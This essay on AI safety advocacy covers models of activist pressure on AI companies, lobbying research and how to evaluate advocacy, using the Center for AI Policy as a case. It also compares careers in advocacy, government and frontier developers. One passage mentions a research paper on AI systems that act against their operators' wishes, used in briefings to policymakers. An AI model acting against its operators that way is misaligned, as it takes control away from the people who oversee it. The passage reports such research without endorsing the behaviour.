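The economists David Baron and Daniel Diermeier call this kind of pressure private politics, because activists try to change a company directly instead of asking the government to do it. In *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (2007), they model a campaign as a demand with a threat of harm if the company refuses and a promise of reward, such as public praise, if it agrees. In the simplest version of the model, the company gives in if meeting the demand would hurt it less than the expected harm and the lost reward combined.

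Suppose a group wants an AI company to pay for outside safety tests that would cost $20 million. The company thinks a boycott would cost it $30 million, but that the group has only a 50 per cent chance of organising one. It expects to lose $15 million by refusing, so it will refuse unless the group's praise for agreeing is worth at least $5 million to it. The group could improve its chances by asking for cheaper tests, or by showing that it can organise a boycott.

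The model also explains why companies sometimes fight demands they could easily meet. Giving in may attract more campaigns, and a reputation for fighting may deter them. OpenAI's subpoenas could have deterred campaigns, whatever the company intended.

In *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), Brayden King and Sarah Soule studied how investors reacted to protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990. They compared each company's share price with the price expected from movements in the wider market. Prices tended to fall by about 1 per cent or less. They fell further when the protest concerned workers or consumers and when it received more press coverage. Companies that had already been in the news a lot were less affected, probably because investors had other information about them.

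In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), King found that boycotts between 1990 and 2005 were more likely to win concessions if they got a lot of media attention, and if the company's sales or reputation had already been falling. Lost sales from the boycott seemed to matter less than the bad publicity.

These conditions only partly hold for frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have had no public share price for a protest to push down. AI companies are already in the news every day, and demand for their products has been growing. Founders who hold a majority of the votes, like Zuckerberg, don't have to worry about other investors removing them. Concentrated control can help a campaign because the campaign has to persuade only one person or a small board, but they can also refuse more easily.

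Customers can switch between chatbots in minutes, which makes an AI company easier to boycott than an electricity supplier. But most people who leave ChatGPT will go to Claude or Gemini, so a boycott gives OpenAI a reason to behave no worse than its rivals on the issue that prompted it, without giving the industry as a whole a reason to slow down. A boycott also doesn't affect business customers with long contracts.

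Employees are a better prospect, because companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But many employees own shares that will be worth more if the company grows, so their interests can be the opposite of the campaigners'. In 2023, OpenAI's staff supported Altman against the nonprofit's board. The company calls it an "outrageous claim" that they did so for the money, and they may well have believed in him, but either way they didn't help a board that wanted to restrain the business.

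An outside campaign's success probably depends as much on what it asks for as on whom it pressures. A company can publish a policy or drop a contract clause with little harm to itself, so a few bad headlines can be enough to make it do so. Halting the development of more powerful models could put it out of business, and no boycott or hunger strike has come close to threatening that much harm.

The attorneys general had more leverage because OpenAI's investors had made their money conditional on a new structure, and a long court fight with two states could have cost the company billions of dollars. Giving the safety committee a veto was a small concession by comparison. Advocates should therefore look for times when a company needs someone's permission, and find out what that person could reasonably demand. OpenAI's 21-day notices to California's attorney general will mark some of these times,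 but the agreement doesn't require him to publish them, so outside groups will need to ask his office or hear from someone inside the company.

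## How can anyone tell whether advocacy worked?

Usually nobody can tell for certain, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the advocate's work. An advocate's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Evaluators can still do better than accept a group's own claims. A sensible first step is to check how often policy changes at all.

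### How often does policy change?

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 US federal policy issues for four years each. Earlier research had often looked at famous fights or bills that reached a vote, which makes lobbying look more eventful than it is. To avoid this, they drew lobbying reports at random, so that the busiest organisations were the most likely to be chosen. They asked a lobbyist at each organisation to name the last federal issue they had worked on, however minor. The answers ranged from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes.

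| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

The book's synopsis says that 60 per cent of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. That is slightly misleading, because the figure counts issues rather than campaigns, and on many of those issues somebody successfully lobbied to keep policy as it was.

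Policy stays the same on most issues anyway, so a group that blocks an AI bill should get less credit than it might claim, and a group that has not changed policy in two years has done no worse than most. These conclusions are only rough guides for AI, because the interviews took place from 1999 to 2002 and the sample probably undercounts lawsuits and minor regulatory matters.

Money was a poor predictor of who would win. Baumgartner and colleagues found that the side that spent more on lobbying won 52 per cent of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won 47 per cent. This is partly because well-funded campaigns tend to attract well-funded opponents, and partly because rich and poor groups often work together. Telephone companies that wanted to abolish a tax on calls, for example, paid for the whole campaign but recruited consumer and Mexican-American groups to represent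 it in public.

One side had a large advantage in resources on only 19 issues. Defenders of existing policy had the advantage on seven of these and won six. Those who wanted change had it on the other 12, and policy changed on five. The book treats both results as signs that the wealthier side tends to win, but five out of 12 is almost exactly the rate at which policy changed across all 98 issues.

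The White House's position mattered more. In the book's statistical model, existing policy had an 88 per cent chance of surviving for two years if the administration wasn't pushing for change, and a 29 per cent chance if it was. It is therefore hard to credit a lobbyist with a new law without first checking what the president wanted.

Money may still matter. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) points out that the two sides' spending can cancel out while a few groups at the top still get their way. Existing policy may also reflect lobbying from years earlier, so the groups that benefit from it now only have to defend it. A Cato Institute review of the book adds that money at least secures a place in the contest, and that the concerns of the poor are missing from Congress's agenda.

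### Why is it hard to connect spending with results?

John de Figueiredo and Brian Richter reviewed research on lobbying in *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (2014). A central difficulty is that groups choose when to lobby. Lobbying will look more powerful than it is if they spend most on bills that would have passed anyway, and useless if they spend most when they are about to lose. Researchers can't separate these cases by comparing heavy spenders with light ones, so they need something close to an experiment, or a model of how groups decide what to spend.

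In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), Karam Kang modelled lobbying on energy legislation in the US Congress of 2007 and 2008. She estimated that lobbying had only a very small effect on whether a policy became law, but that the policies were worth so much to energy companies that their average return on lobbying was still over 130 per cent. Lobbying can therefore be worth paying for even when it rarely changes the result. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, and the return measures companies' profits, not benefits to the public.

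#### Who gets the credit?

Many groups usually work on the same law, and each can claim full credit for it. Suppose a law on AI audits passes by one vote. One group wrote the bill, another persuaded a committee chair to hold a hearing, and a third ran the advertisements that won over the last senator. If the bill needed all three, each group can truthfully say that the bill would have failed without that group's work. If each spent $1 million, each can also report that it won a law for $1 million. A donor who funded all three and adds up their reports will think her $3 million paid for three laws instead of one.

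If any two of the three groups would have been enough, taking away one changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though there would have been no law if none of them had acted. To avoid both mistakes, the donor can judge the three groups together and then ask what her own money added to what other donors had already promised.

The sponsors of SB 53 and the groups that helped defeat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws raise the same problem. Their claims may all be partly true, but nobody can add them together.

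Timing also makes advocacy hard to evaluate. Baumgartner and colleagues found that after four years, significant policy changes were twice as common as modest ones, so a campaign may achieve nothing for years and then get most of what it wanted. Until then, it looks much like a campaign that will never succeed. Opponents may also respond to a successful campaign by spending more, which may leave the bill's chances where they started.

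### Which methods help?

**Process tracing** means breaking a claim of influence into steps and testing each one against other explanations. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an American advocacy group that closed in 2025, made a claim that could be tested this way. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that CAIP endorsed Tom Kean Jr., a Republican congressman, after he pledged to promote AI safety. Kean later sent AI companies a letter with pointed questions about their security commitments, and some of its language echoed CAIP's candidate survey.

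An evaluator would first check that Kean saw the survey before he wrote the letter. If he didn't, the claim is false, but if he did, it could still be a coincidence. She would then look for the same phrases in earlier letters and news articles, which his staff might have copied instead. An early draft with CAIP's wording pasted into it would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders rarely see such drafts, and even one wouldn't show that Kean would have stayed silent without CAIP.

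**Comparison with similar campaigns** can show whether a campaign's result is unusual. But no two campaigns are alike, and the comparison's outcome can depend on whom the evaluator counts as a supporter, as it did when ControlAI's allies compared its campaign with eight other British ones.

**Interviews with officials** can reveal whose advice they used, but officials may be too polite to call a group useless or may not want to admit that someone else wrote their amendment. It helps to ask an open question, as Baumgartner and colleagues did when they asked people on each side of an issue to name the main participants. An evaluator can do the same before revealing which group she is assessing. She should also ask the group's opponents, since they have less reason to flatter it.

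In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt advise funders to **judge the advocate instead of the campaign**. A good campaign can fail because of an election or a scandal, and a tactic that worked once may fail the next time because opponents have learned from it. They therefore recommend looking at an organisation's record over many years, including how well it adapts and whether people in politics respect it.

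This is sensible, but reputation can mislead. *Fortune* magazine surveyed Washington insiders to list the 25 most powerful lobbying groups. Baumgartner and colleagues found that having an ally on that list did not measurably help. Groups on the list were fighting each other in 17 of the 98 issues, which may explain part of the result. It still suggests that insiders' opinion of a group is weak evidence of what the group can achieve.

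### A worked cost-effectiveness estimate

Donors have to decide without certainty, so some estimate what a campaign is worth. Suppose a campaign costs $1 million and supports a bill that would be worth $1 billion to the public. If the campaign raises the bill's chance of passing by 2 percentage points, its expected benefit is 2% of $1 billion, which is $20 million, or $20 for each dollar spent.

The campaign might also backfire, for instance by turning AI safety into a cause that one party feels it must oppose. Suppose there is a 10 per cent risk of this, and it would lower the bill's chance of passing by 10 points. The average effect is then 90 per cent of 2 points minus 10 per cent of 10 points, or 0.8 points.

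| Assumption | Average change in the bill's chance | Expected benefit | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small effect | +0.2 points | $2 million | $2 |
| Medium effect | +2 points | $20 million | $20 |
| Large effect | +5 points | $50 million | $50 |
| Medium effect, 10% risk of backfire | +0.8 points | $8 million | $8 |
| Medium effect, 20% risk of backfire | −0.4 points | −$4 million | −$4 |

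Suppose the donor could get $10 of benefit per dollar from another charity. She should fund the campaign if it adds 2 points to the bill's chance of passing with no risk of backfire, but not if it adds 0.2. The answer depends mainly on the change in the bill's chance, which nobody can measure. Detecting a 2-point difference directly would take thousands of similar bills, some with a campaign and some without. The law's value is also uncertain, but that doesn't matter when the donor is choosing between two campaigns for the same bill.

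Past research can rule out some guesses about a campaign's effect. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that a side seeking change had a 17 per cent chance of success over two years if its position in resources was weak, and 32 per cent if it was strong. That 15-point difference is for a whole coalition, and the extra resources may not have caused all of it. A gain of five points from a single $1 million campaign therefore seems optimistic on a crowded subject like frontier AI, though it is more plausible on an obscure one. The advantage had also disappeared after four years, so some campaigns may only make a law pass sooner. If the bill would have passed two years later anyway, the donor has paid for only two years of the law's benefits.

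### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP is a good test of these methods because its director published an unusually full account of its work when it was running out of money. CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. It wanted Congress to require private audits of the most advanced AI systems and to create a government office that could block a system's release if it found the audit inadequate.

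Green-Lowe reported that in under two years CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, hosted 20 events and appeared in 46 news stories. These figures show that its staff worked hard, but not that they changed anything. He also listed some results:

- Three congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to their AI bills.
- Three sponsors quoted CAIP in press releases, out of about a dozen bills that it endorsed.
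- Several offices invited it to propose AI safety measures for the annual defence and spending bills, and it submitted 15.

The accepted edits are the strongest of these, because each changed the text of a bill. But none of the three bills passed. Green-Lowe wouldn't name the offices, because doing so would break Washington's norms, so outsiders can't check the claim. He also said CAIP had shifted press coverage of AI safety groups from suspicion to support. That shift is much harder to credit to one organisation, since other groups were talking to the same journalists.

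CAIP's failure to get a law passed is weak evidence against it, because policy rarely changes within two years. Green-Lowe didn't expect quick success. He wanted CAIP to have a bill and good contacts ready for when a disaster or a mass movement made Congress want to act. A funder can't easily test such a plan in advance, and CAIP closed before anyone could see how it would have worked. Mandatory audits later gained support without CAIP, both in Illinois and among groups lobbying the Senate, though CAIP may have helped make the idea familiar.

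#### Why did it close?

In May 2025 CAIP had about $150,000 left and needed at least $1.6 million a year for its ten staff. Several large funders, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, had turned down its requests for money. According to Green-Lowe, none of them gave him a specific criticism of CAIP's work. Some said they had better uses for the money or no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer. Others had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't worth funding.

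A former employee gave some of the reasons Green-Lowe had left out. CAIP had hired too quickly, put some people in the wrong jobs and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about the group's direction, and two founding members left early. The former employee had at first blamed funders' attitude to advocacy, but gave CAIP's own mistakes more weight after talking to people who knew the funders. But none of those people thought CAIP had done more harm than good.

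Readers of Green-Lowe's appeal suggested other reasons. One thought that donors to AI safety groups had become cautious because of hostile press coverage about them. Another suspected that funders with ties to AI companies avoid groups that might slow those companies down, but was unsure that this explained CAIP's problems. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had helped fund CAIP, which counts against the theory.

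The funders' decision may have been right, but their stated reasons were thin. Earlier donors' reasons for supporting CAIP were also thin. In 2024, several of them each gave it at least $100,000 after a half-hour video call. In both years, CAIP's income seems to have depended heavily on its reputation among people who had not studied its work closely.

### Should the field have fewer researchers and more advocates?

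Green-Lowe also argued that funders were neglecting advocacy in general. Using organisations' websites and LinkedIn, he counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on US AI governance and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He left out CAIP's ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. He didn't publish the list of people, so others can't easily check how he classified them.

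He thought the ratio should be reversed. AI companies have strong incentives to release products quickly, and in his view only political pressure can change that. Research helps mainly by making advocates more effective, so it is worth less when there are few of them. He compared this to building houses, where a surveyor is very useful to a crew of 1,000 but almost useless to a crew of two, who need another carpenter, even one who has to learn the trade first.

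He blamed the imbalance partly on the funders' backgrounds. By his count, the main AI safety funders employed the equivalent of 19 researchers and five experts in political advocacy to assess grants. He had an interest in the argument, since these funders had rejected the advocacy group he headed, but that doesn't make it wrong. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a later essay, repeats his ratio and argues that additional effort would do more good in advocacy than in research. It adds that industry had seven times as many meetings with the European Commission about AI in 2023 as civil society did.

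The house-building comparison assumes that research helps only the advocates in his count, but companies, regulators and foreign governments can all use the same paper at no extra cost. Advocates also need new evidence. *Best practices already exist*, which makes a similar case for advocacy, accepts that some research has been essential. It gives the example of a paper on AI systems that act against their operators' wishes, which featured in most of its author's presentations to policymakers.

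The count also leaves out much of the advocacy on AI. Many of the groups that opposed the 2025 moratorium, for example, were not AI specialists. A child-safety group or a union can pressure Congress without employing anyone Green-Lowe would have counted.

Researchers may also make poor lobbyists. Green-Lowe himself says that the best advocates are usually outgoing, while research attracts people who like to read and write alone. Bad research mostly wastes money, but bad advocacy can do lasting damage by turning an issue partisan or producing a flawed law. Supporters of advocacy answer that AI was going to become a political issue anyway. It did become one in the 2026 elections, but a clumsy campaign could still make matters worse.

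These replies weaken the case for reversing the ratio, but they don't show that the existing ratio was right. That depends on how much one more advocate would achieve compared with one more researcher, which a count of current staff doesn't measure. The case for more advocates is strongest where a detailed proposal already exists and nobody is promoting it. CAIP was the only listed endorser of a 2024 bill that would have spent $5 million on ways for synthetic DNA sellers to check their customers. Green-Lowe says Congress takes a lack of endorsements as a sign that experts don't think a risk is important.

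### What has changed in funding since 2025?

Much more money now supports stricter AI rules, but a lot of it has gone into elections. The former CAIP employee guessed in 2025 that direct advocacy received about $20 million a year, or 2.5 per cent of all spending on AI safety. The true share could have been from 1 to 15 per cent, because many gifts are private. Public First says it alone spent more than three times that $20 million on the 2026 elections. A group that wants to brief congressional staff or draft bills can't count on that money.

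Charitable funders have changed more slowly. Open Philanthropy hired a governance specialist in April 2025, and Longview advertised for an AI policy expert that June. An Open Philanthropy employee wrote that its strategy favours advocacy and communications, but that it took time to find staff who could assess such work. The Future of Life Institute gave Encode a fairly large grant, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported CAIP, said in 2025 that it would limit its grants to 501(c)(4) groups. Nobody seems to have repeated Green-Lowe's count, so we don't know whether the ratio has changed.

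Small donors can give to 501(c)(4) groups, which many foundations can't or won't fund, but have trouble telling which are good. In a discussion of *Stop donating to AI safety research*, one donor complained that lobbying is too opaque to judge. He preferred ControlAI because it writes so much about what it does, but when he offered it money, he learned that it was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more.

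## When is outside work a better choice than a job inside?

Outside work is usually the better choice for people who are good at persuading legislators or the public, or who want to criticise AI companies freely. A government role usually suits people who could write the rules or carry them out. A job at a frontier developer makes most sense for safety work that needs the company's unreleased models.

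80,000 Hours, the careers charity, recommends US government work to people who are well suited to it, but recommends advocacy only "sometimes", to people with an especially good personal fit. On jobs at frontier developers, it says "it's complicated". It also cites a survey in which leaders in AI safety named advocacy as the most under-resourced part of their field relative to its importance. These views are compatible, because advocacy can badly need more people even if it suits few of those who ask for advice.

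### The three positions compared

| | Outside advocate | Government role | Job at a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal power | None | Some, usually through a superior | Little, except for senior staff and directors |
| Access to information | Public documents and whatever insiders share | Draft laws and confidential reports | Unreleased models and company plans, though junior staff see less |
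| Freedom to speak | High, within what the group and its donors accept | Low while in the job | Low, and sometimes limited after leaving |
| Credibility | With the public, and with officials who want a view from outside the industry | With other officials, and with anyone who lobbies them | With engineers and journalists, but less with people who suspect a financial interest |
| Dependence | Often on a few donors | On one party, in Congress and in political posts | On one employer, often through shares |
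| Replaceability | A group may have no other good candidate | A replacement may do the job well but care less about AI | The company has many skilled applicants |
| Main risk of harm | Losing legislators' trust, or making AI safety a partisan cause | A bad rule that is hard to reverse | Speeding up the development of dangerous systems |
| Security and openings | A small but growing job market | High turnover in political posts; slow hiring in agencies | High pay and very competitive hiring |
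| What it prepares a person for | Campaigning, communications and policy work | Most policy jobs, including advocacy | Technical work elsewhere, including in government |

The main trade-off is between power and freedom. A congressional aide may fix a bill's worst clause a month before any advocate sees it. But if she dislikes the bill, she has to persuade her boss in private, and if she fails, she must help pass it or resign. An advocate can publicly criticize a weak bill on the day it appears.

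80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* argues for the aide's job, mainly because carrying out a policy well is often harder than thinking of one. Congress passed major laws on the opioid epidemic in 2016 and 2018, for example, but they dealt mainly with prescriptions. Illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase in deaths, which continued through 2022. An AI law could go wrong in the same way if the technology changes after the law passes, and most of the people who could correct it would be working in government.

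Insiders can also stop bad ideas early. *Working in US AI policy* (80,000 Hours, 2019) reports that federal employees said they had rarely been responsible for remarkably good policies, but thought they had more often prevented policies that would have done unintended harm. Nobody has checked their accounts, but an outside advocate would find it hard to prevent harmful policies this way, because many drafts are dropped before outsiders hear of them.

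Timing is another reason to be in government already. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Someone who applied for a government job after the attacks would probably have been too late to influence the law, since agencies can take months to hire and a security clearance can take more than a year. Outside advocates can prepare for such a moment by having a bill ready, as the Center for AI Policy tried to do, but they can't choose when officials will look at it.

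#### Party, harm and job security

Government work often means choosing a party. Congressional staff nearly always stay with the one they start in, and even a past donation can rule a person out of some jobs. In December 2026, this affects where people should look for work, because Democrats are about to take over the committees in Congress while a Republican president still fills the political posts in agencies. Career civil servants keep their jobs when the president changes, but 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a junior civil service job because promotion to an influential one takes a long time. An advocate can work with both parties, as Encode does.

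80,000 Hours thinks that government carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most other work on AI governance. A think tank can correct a misguided report, but officials may spend years trying to undo a harmful rule. A single mistake by an advocate usually does less damage, though it can set back other people's work as well as her own. Legislators have little time, and an aide who sits through one bad meeting about AI safety may turn down the next group that asks for one.

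Congressional staff often work more than 60 hours a week when Congress is in session, and junior pay is low, according to *The US AI policy landscape*. But a good intern can reach an influential policy job in two or three years. Advocates outside government may wait years for a result, which is hard on people who need regular signs of progress.

Finally, the order of jobs matters. 80,000 Hours says that people usually find it easier to move from government into advocacy than the reverse. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because advocacy groups want people who have worked in government. Someone who likes both options equally should therefore try government first, unless they expect the most important decisions on AI within two or three years and could only get a junior government job, where they might spend much of that time answering constituents' phone calls.

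### Does working at an AI company blunt criticism?

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023, substantially revised in August 2024) makes a careful case for taking some of these jobs. Safety researchers inside a frontier developer can use stronger models, more computing power and better experimental tools than most outsiders. People who write safety procedures can talk to the engineers who must follow them. Other companies may also follow a responsible company's example. Anthropic adopted a "responsible scaling policy" in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar policies within about a year. But these policies were voluntary, and a company can later weaken a voluntary commitment, as Google did with its promise on weapons.

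The same guide warns against most of the jobs on offer. It says that nearly all of them, including sales and marketing, mainly make the company more successful and bring very powerful AI sooner. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up that progress, with exceptions for roles that directly reduce severe risks, such as research on controlling AI or protecting models from theft.

80,000 Hours has ties to Anthropic through its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The guide discloses this, and its advice against most jobs at the AI companies doesn't seem to favour Anthropic.

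*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives engineers who ask the same question a simpler answer, which is always "No". The writer believes that nobody knows how to control AI that is smarter than people, so work that brings it closer also brings human extinction closer. The writer thinks this applies to safety staff too, because companies use much of their research to improve products and to justify building more powerful models.

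Readers who don't share the writer's view of extinction needn't accept "always". But the essay also raises practical problems for anyone who plans to be a critic on the inside:

- **Access:** A company that fears leaks will keep its most sensitive information for senior staff, so a new employee may never see what she hoped to expose.
- **Timing:** An employee can usually blow the whistle only once. The law may stop the company from dismissing her, but managers can still move her away from sensitive work. She may therefore keep waiting for better evidence until it is too late.
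- **Proof:** Evidence that alarms an expert may not convince a legislator.

Working at an AI company may also change an employee's views. Some people 80,000 Hours consulted feared that she would come to take the risks less seriously because her colleagues did, rather than because she had heard good arguments. Employees may also own shares they would lose by leaving early, and some have found it hard to resign as soon as they thought they should. In an earlier guide, 80,000 Hours points out that the best policy might be to slow or stop AI development, and that someone with strong ties to the companies may struggle to reach that conclusion or argue for it.

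Events at OpenAI give some support to both sides. In 2024 several senior members of its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control very powerful AI, resigned. Despite their seniority, they had reportedly been unable to get the 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing power that the company had publicly promised the team. OpenAI dissolved the team after the resignations.

But working there didn't silence everyone, as the open letters and court filing from former employees show. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, later founded the AI Futures Project, a research group. Most of the strongest public criticism came from people who had left or were about to leave. We can't tell how many others softened their views and stayed, because they have no reason to announce it. Someone who takes such a job to speak out later should therefore decide in advance what would make her leave, and save enough money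 to quit.

#### "Someone else will do it anyway"

People often defend taking a job at an AI company by saying that someone else would do it if they didn't. If the company's second choice would do 90 per cent as much work, the first choice adds only the remaining 10 per cent by accepting, whether the work does good or harm.

80,000 Hours finds this argument weak. The company made the offer because it expected her to do better than the next candidate, and if the work is harmful, doing it better does more harm. Fast hiring and high salaries also suggest that these companies are short of skilled people, so they might hire both candidates. By the same argument, safety researchers would add only 10 per cent to the good work.

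When a candidate turns down a government job, the person hired instead may be just as able but have other priorities. A senator's office, for example, will always find someone to handle technology policy, but that person may spend the time on broadband rather than AI. An advocacy group may have no one else to hire. Some groups have trouble finding good candidates, partly because advocacy has no established training route like the fellowships for researchers. A good advocate can therefore make a larger difference than her job title suggests, but a group short of candidates may also hire a bad one.

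### Why advocates and insiders need each other

An official who wants stricter AI rules usually has to show her superiors that the rules would work and that somebody outside government wants them. If only companies reply to her proposal, she seems to be causing trouble for no reason. Outside groups can supply supporters, evidence and draft wording, as the sponsors of SB 53 did for Scott Wiener.

Advocates need officials even more. ControlAI, for example, needed Alex Sobel to introduce its bill. Company employees and outsiders also depend on each other, because employees have the evidence, while outside journalists can publish it and outside lawyers can protect the person who provides it.

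A person choosing between inside and outside work should ask which is short of people on the issue she cares about. If three legislators want to introduce an AI audit bill and nobody has written one, an advocate who can draft it is more useful than another sympathetic aide. If several groups have drafts and the relevant committee won't look at them, an aide on that committee would be more useful than another group.

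### What are a former official's connections worth?

People move between government, companies and advocacy so often that critics speak of a "revolving door". Nathan Calvin went from a Senate committee to Encode. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance work before becoming chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* New presidents also recruit staff from think tanks that share their politics. These examples show that such moves are possible, but not how often people manage them.

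*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) measured the financial value of moving from government into lobbying by studying people who had worked for members of Congress before joining lobbying firms. Former staff may earn more because of their ability and knowledge of Congress rather than their contacts. The researchers therefore looked at what happened when a lobbyist's old boss left Congress, since the lobbyist then lost a contact but kept her skills. They compared her with lobbyists whose old bosses were in the same party and chamber and had stayed.

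Blanes i Vidal and colleagues call a lobbyist's connection to a senator she once worked for "a perishable asset". When the senator left office, the former aide's lobbying revenue fell by 24 per cent. That was about $182,000 a year for a typical former aide, counting the full value of every contract she worked on. The researchers found no decline before the senator left, which suggests that the departure caused the fall. Revenue was still about 20 per cent lower three years later.

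The loss depended on the senator's committee. It was 36 per cent if the senator had served on the Finance Committee and 31 per cent for Appropriations. Aides whose bosses had served on neither saw no statistically significant fall. AI bills often go to other committees, such as Senate Commerce, so a former aide's contacts there may be worth less. But the data end in 2008, when few clients paid for lobbying on AI.

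Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, asked whether lobbyists sell contacts or expertise. They used lobbyists' campaign donations as a sign of whom they knew. When a politician moved from a health committee to a defence one, lobbyists connected to that politician tended to switch from health to defence too. Lobbyists who sold only their knowledge of health policy would have had no reason to switch.

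Expertise still mattered. Politicians mostly had ties to lobbyists of their own party, but less so when the lobbyist was an expert. Both contacts and expertise brought in extra money, though contacts did so more consistently. Lobbyists with ties to a party also earned more when it was in power. Bertrand and colleagues found no similar rise for experts when Congress became busy with their subject, apparently because other lobbyists started working on it too.

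Neither paper shows that connected lobbyists change laws. Clients pay for access because they expect something from it, but they could be wrong. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues also left out lobbyists who work directly for a charity or company, as many AI advocates do. It makes sense for an advocacy group to use a new recruit's contacts soon and help her become an expert, so that she is still useful when control of Congress changes.

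Critics of the revolving door worry that it favours whoever can pay most, and these findings support that worry. An AI company can usually pay a well-connected aide far more than a charity can. Aides who hope for such an offer may also be lenient with the industry while still in government. Federal law makes some senior congressional staff wait a year before lobbying former colleagues. Contacts lose value with time, so the wait makes lobbying a less attractive next job, but it also applies to staff who join charities.

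### Three cases

#### A former legislative staffer

She spent four years working on technology policy for a Democratic senator, who is still in office. An advocacy group has offered her a job lobbying Congress for independent audits of frontier developers. A developer has offered her more money to lobby for its own positions.

She should join the advocacy group. 80,000 Hours ranks experience as a government or legislative staffer as the best preparation for advocacy, and her contacts will be most useful while the senator remains. The developer may want some of the same laws, but as its employee she would have to argue its side when they disagree. Someone who needs the higher salary could reasonably choose the developer for the money, though not for greater influence.

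An offer from a Senate committee to work on AI bills would reverse the answer. Democrats will control the committees from January, and committee staff are more involved than most aides in writing legislation. She could still move to the advocacy group in two years, with better contacts than she has now. If she turns the committee down, she may not get a second offer.

#### A machine-learning researcher with an offer from a frontier developer

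The job is to help train the company's next model. The researcher worries about AI's dangers, and the recruiter has told her she could probably move to the safety team later.

She should turn the job down. Its main effect would be to make the company's models more powerful, and the move to safety is only a possibility. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to try other roles. She doesn't need the job for training either. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* points out that anyone good enough to get such an offer can probably already do high-quality research elsewhere.

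She should apply to a government testing body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or to an independent evaluator such as METR. She will earn less, but can study dangerous models without helping to build them. Full-time advocacy would make less use of her skills. If her employer allows it, she can still explain her research to legislators, who may trust her more because she doesn't work for a company whose models she is discussing.

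The answer would be reversed if she had a firm offer of a safety or security job that she couldn't do as well outside. Protecting models from theft is the clearest example, because 80,000 Hours thinks this is useful even at an irresponsible company. Before signing, she should ask a lawyer what she could say after leaving. She should also keep close friends outside the company and avoid expenses that only its salary could cover. None of this would persuade someone who believes, as the essay's writer does, that the whole enterprise is likely to end in extinction.

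#### A campaigner from another cause

He has spent eight years running campaigns for a children's charity and now wants to work on AI. He has no technical background.

Someone who works for a charity that legislators already know should stay outside government and the AI companies, and ask the charity to take up AI before looking for another job. Some legislators will listen to the charity when they would ignore a group they see as part of the AI safety movement. Child-safety groups had this advantage in 2025, when they helped turn Senator Marsha Blackburn against the moratorium on state AI laws.

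His lack of technical training is less of a problem than he may think. Some advocates told 80,000 Hours that applicants overestimate how much expertise they need. He should learn enough to answer a legislator's questions and know when to bring in a specialist. In Congress he might have to start in a junior role. An AI company would probably want him for a communications job, which 80,000 Hours advises against taking unless people are very confident that the company is a force for good.

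The answer would reverse if the charity refused to let him work on the risks that worry him most. A children's charity has good reason to campaign about chatbots, but its trustees may not want to spend donors' money on preventing people from losing control of AI. If that is his main concern, he should move to a specialist AI group. He would lose the backing of the charity's reputation but keep his skill at building coalitions, which AI groups need.

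### Cheap ways to test fit

People can learn a lot about these jobs before leaving their current one. Most of the following tests take between an evening and a month.

- **Write two pages for a legislator.** Choose one AI bill, explain what it does and ask for one change. Then ask someone who has worked in a legislature what she would do after reading it. If she can't tell what the request is, the writer needs practice.
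- **Volunteer for a campaign.** Groups need people to phone voters or knock on doors. Someone who dreads a second evening of refusals will probably dislike organising.
- **Talk to people who do the work.** 80,000 Hours says that 20 to 30 informal conversations are not unusual for someone trying to enter a new part of Washington policy. A few days in Washington, London or a state capital can cover the first several. This is also a fair test of temperament, because much of advocacy consists of similar conversations.
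- **Comment on a proposed rule.** This shows whether a person enjoys the detail that government work involves.
- **Take a short course.** BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, runs a selective course on governing frontier AI that takes six days full-time.
- **Try independent research for about a month.** 80,000 Hours advises against going on much longer without funding or very encouraging feedback. Some people do better in a team, so a bad month alone doesn't rule out a research job.
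- **Ask former employees about an AI company.** Current staff may be honest, but they are mostly people who believe in the company's decisions. Those who left can explain what they were unable to change.

Some of these tests leave a record. Government employers may read an applicant's social media posts, and working for a candidate can tie a person to one party. Volunteering in an election is therefore a good test for someone who has already chosen a party, but a non-partisan group is a safer start for anyone else.
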